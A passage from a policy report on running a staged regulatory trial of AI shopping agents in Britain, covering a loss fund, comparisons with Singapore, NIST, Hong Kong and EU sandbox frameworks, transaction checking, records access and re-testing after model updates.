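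Before stage 3, the company would also have to deposit £250,000 to cover losses, or insure itself for that amount. Users would lose £125,000 if every agent spent its whole weekly budget wrongly. A cap of £50 per user per week on refund claims would limit retailers' losses to the other £125,000. Without a cap, a faulty agent could claim refunds on three months of purchases in one night. As in Peccioli, an insurer would have no accident rate to work from, but it would know the most it might have to pay in refunds and lost purchases.

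A retailer could recover its loss from the fund by showing that a refund claim was false, without proving that the company had been careless. It should also get a small fixed payment for its staff's time. The robot trials offer little evidence of how well such a fund would work. The argument for it is that it would be fair, because a retailer outside the trial has not chosen to take the risk.

### How do current proposals compare?

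Singapore has the most detailed guidance on deploying agents. The government launched its framework on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Its recommendations match several of the eight rules. IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible actions such as payments, a gradual rollout, and logs that don't let anyone delete a failure. It also recommends blocking an action by default if the system cannot reach the person who should approve it.

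The framework gives examples of organisations that already work this way. Dayos, an automation company, sorts its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake could do and whether someone could undo it. An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, and a reviewer checks a selection of these every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

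Singapore's technology agency, GovTech, expanded its use of coding agents in steps. It first allowed them only for its own employees, on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. It is now extending them to developers in other agencies and plans to include contractors later. GovTech also used the first phase to prepare controls, including central logs, for the next one.

These are good practices for IMDA's intended readers, organisations that have already decided to use an agent. The framework does not set up a trial that ends in a decision on a law. Organisations keep the undeletable logs for their own analysis and compliance, so outsiders would not necessarily learn from them. The worked trial could adopt most of IMDA's technical advice, but the FCA would have to add the legal question, the pass mark and the duty to publish.

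The *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) from NIST, the US standards institute, sets out plans for voluntary guidelines, support for open protocols that agents use to communicate, and research on how an agent proves its identity. NIST also plans to develop security evaluations. In the shopping trial, an identity standard would let a retailer check which company runs an agent and whose money it can spend. A shared security test would make trials easier to compare. Neither would settle whether a regulator should change its rules on payments.

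Britain has more of the legal parts in place. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) describes a two-step approach, with a sandbox for companies still experimenting and live testing for those ready to serve customers. PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the FCA plans a framework for agents' identity, the authority users delegate to them, accountability, and how they carry out transactions. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA also intends to hold an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with companies and policymakers. The sprint would be a good time to choose the rule and pass mark for a first trial.

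In Hong Kong's sandbox for agentic AI, 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners are testing 36 uses, including fraud prevention and risk management (Cheng, 2026, *Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox*). Testing this many uses should reveal many kinds of failure, but each use may not get enough transactions of the same kind to measure how often serious failures occur.

The European Union's new principles for sandboxes could make demanding trials harder to justify. The Commission proposed them on 9 September 2026, and *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The Brussels Times reports that the version member states agreed in December asks them to keep the administrative burden low for authorities and companies. That is reasonable when a company only wants advice, but one that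 wants an exemption from a consumer protection rule should expect more paperwork.

### Who would check the transactions?

A regulator may not have the staff for such a trial. The police in the Tsukuba dispute lacked technical expertise, and the American drone regulator collected flight records without a plan for analysing them.

Comparing all the orders and claims in stage 3 of the shopping trial with the users' instructions would take 2,500 hours at five minutes per transaction, or about six people working full time for 12 weeks. Checking one transaction in 20 would take only 125 hours, but even if all 1,500 checks were clean, they would only put an upper limit of 1 in 500 on the error rate.

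The company could pay for outside checkers, like the testing firms in Singapore's assurance sandbox, provided the FCA chose them. Software could also do much of the routine comparison. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reports that the regulator plans to automate more of its supervision and intervene more quickly. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), the Mills Review of AI in retail finance, whose results the FCA published in July 2026, recommended this shift and a larger AI Lab.

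Automated checkers need testing too, especially if they use the same model as the shopping agent. People should plant known errors among the transactions and count how many the checkers find.

Even with this help, a regulator could run only a few full trials at once. If each of the 36 uses in Hong Kong needed six checkers, the total would be 216. The regulator should therefore keep full trials for cases where it is seriously considering changing the law. Most other companies need only advice or help with test methods, which take far fewer people.

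### Would companies hand over their records?

Companies have not always been open with regulators about their agents. In November 2026 the DRCF, a forum of four British regulators, wrote to ministers about personal agents (DRCF, 2026). According to the letter, as quoted in *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026), some companies had engaged early, but "engagement has not been consistently early or open".

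In the shopping trial, the FCA could get most of the facts without relying on the company. The payment provider could send it each payment record directly, and retailers could report disputed refunds. The company would still have to supply the user's instructions and the agent's messages, but only for the trial. It could keep its model and its other customers' data private. The FCA could publish an account of each failure after a few months, without commercial details.

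The FCA also has more to offer than many regulators. Albu reports that it has asked financial companies to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities they would take on. A bank will probably be more willing to accept these payments if the FCA has settled what counts as the customer's consent. The FCA can also intervene against a company that offers a regulated service without authorisation.

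These incentives would not reach every company. One whose users confirm every purchase does not need the exemption, so it could stay out of the voluntary trial and keep its records to itself. To learn about failures at such companies, the FCA would need a general duty to report serious incidents, inside and outside the sandbox.

### Would the results be out of date?

A developer may replace its model before a 40-week trial ends. In the example, the company would have to keep the same version throughout stage 3, except for urgent security fixes. This is a disadvantage, because its competitors could improve their agents during those 12 weeks.

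After the trial, the amount of re-testing should depend on what has changed. IMDA suggests a light review for small changes to an agent's instructions and a full review for a new model. For a small change, the company could repeat its mock-shop tests, with a test added for every earlier failure. This might take a few hours.

A new model could first run in parallel with the approved one. It would propose orders without placing them, and checkers would compare its choices with the approved model's. This can't fully test refund claims, because a retailer's reply depends on what the agent wrote. The new model would therefore handle real claims for a small group of users, who would confirm each message at first.

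The company could then collect evidence faster than in the original trial. If it had 100,000 users and moved a tenth of them to the new model, it would reach 30,000 transactions in three weeks. The weekly cap and the brake would still limit the damage if the new model was worse.

Much of the legal result could also remain useful after the model is replaced. A rule that allows one authentication to cover a £50 budget, provided the agent passes certain tests and keeps certain records, does not depend on a particular version of the model. Albu reports that the FCA already intends to keep assessing agents' services as they change. New tests would be needed when agents start doing something new, such as bargaining with a retailer's own agent, and the FCA could require a short trial of that activity before extending the permission to it.
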